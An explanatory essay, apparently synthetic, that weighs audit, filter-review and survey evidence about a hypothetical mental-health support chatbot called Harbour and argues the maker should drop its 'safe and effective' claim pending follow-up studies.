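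Harbour is a hypothetical support app for adults whose maker wants to advertise it as "safe and effective". In a controlled audit written by clinicians, 96% of its replies met the criteria. Harbour has 2 million conversations a month. Its filter flagged 10,000 of last month's conversations, and clinicians read all of the flagged ones and found 12 failures. In a survey, 88% of current users said Harbour helped them. The company has no data on what happens to users afterwards.

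The audit supports the narrow claim that Harbour usually responds well to the kinds of message in the test. Somebody should read the 4% of replies that failed before accepting even that as good news. The failures hardly matter if those replies only lack disclaimers, but if they are all replies to hints, the app has a serious weakness that the overall pass rate doesn't show.

The 12 failures may be only some of the total, because nobody has read any of the other 1,990,000 conversations. If one in 1,000 of those came from someone at risk whom the filter missed, and Harbour failed a fifth of them, there would be about 400 more failures. The company can't call failures rare until it has read a sample of those conversations, including extra ones that show faint signs of danger.

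The survey shows that people who still use Harbour like it. It leaves out those who stopped, and it can't show whether anyone's symptoms improved.

Good results from all three methods support one another to some extent when the risk is an explicit mention of suicide, but not when all three would miss the harm. For example, a woman might talk to Harbour every evening and gradually stop seeing her friends. The test does not cover months of use, her messages contain no crisis for the filter to flag, and she says in the survey that Harbour is the best part of her day. All three methods would miss her for the same reason, so their agreement is no evidence that cases like hers are rare.

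On this evidence, Harbour should stay available to adults, provided that none of the failed replies was serious enough to block a release. Its users value it, the known failures are few, and withdrawing it would affect people in ways that nobody has measured. The company should stop calling it "safe and effective". It could truthfully say that Harbour's replies met clinicians' criteria in 96% of test cases, and that nobody yet knows whether the chatbot improves mental health.

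The company should read a random sample of unflagged conversations within weeks, and start a linked follow-up and a trial against an ordinary chatbot within months. If the sample turned up hundreds of missed failures, the company should limit new sign-ups until it had fixed them. If the trial found no advantage over the ordinary chatbot, the company could still sell Harbour as a pleasant place to talk, but could not call it "effective" in advertisements.
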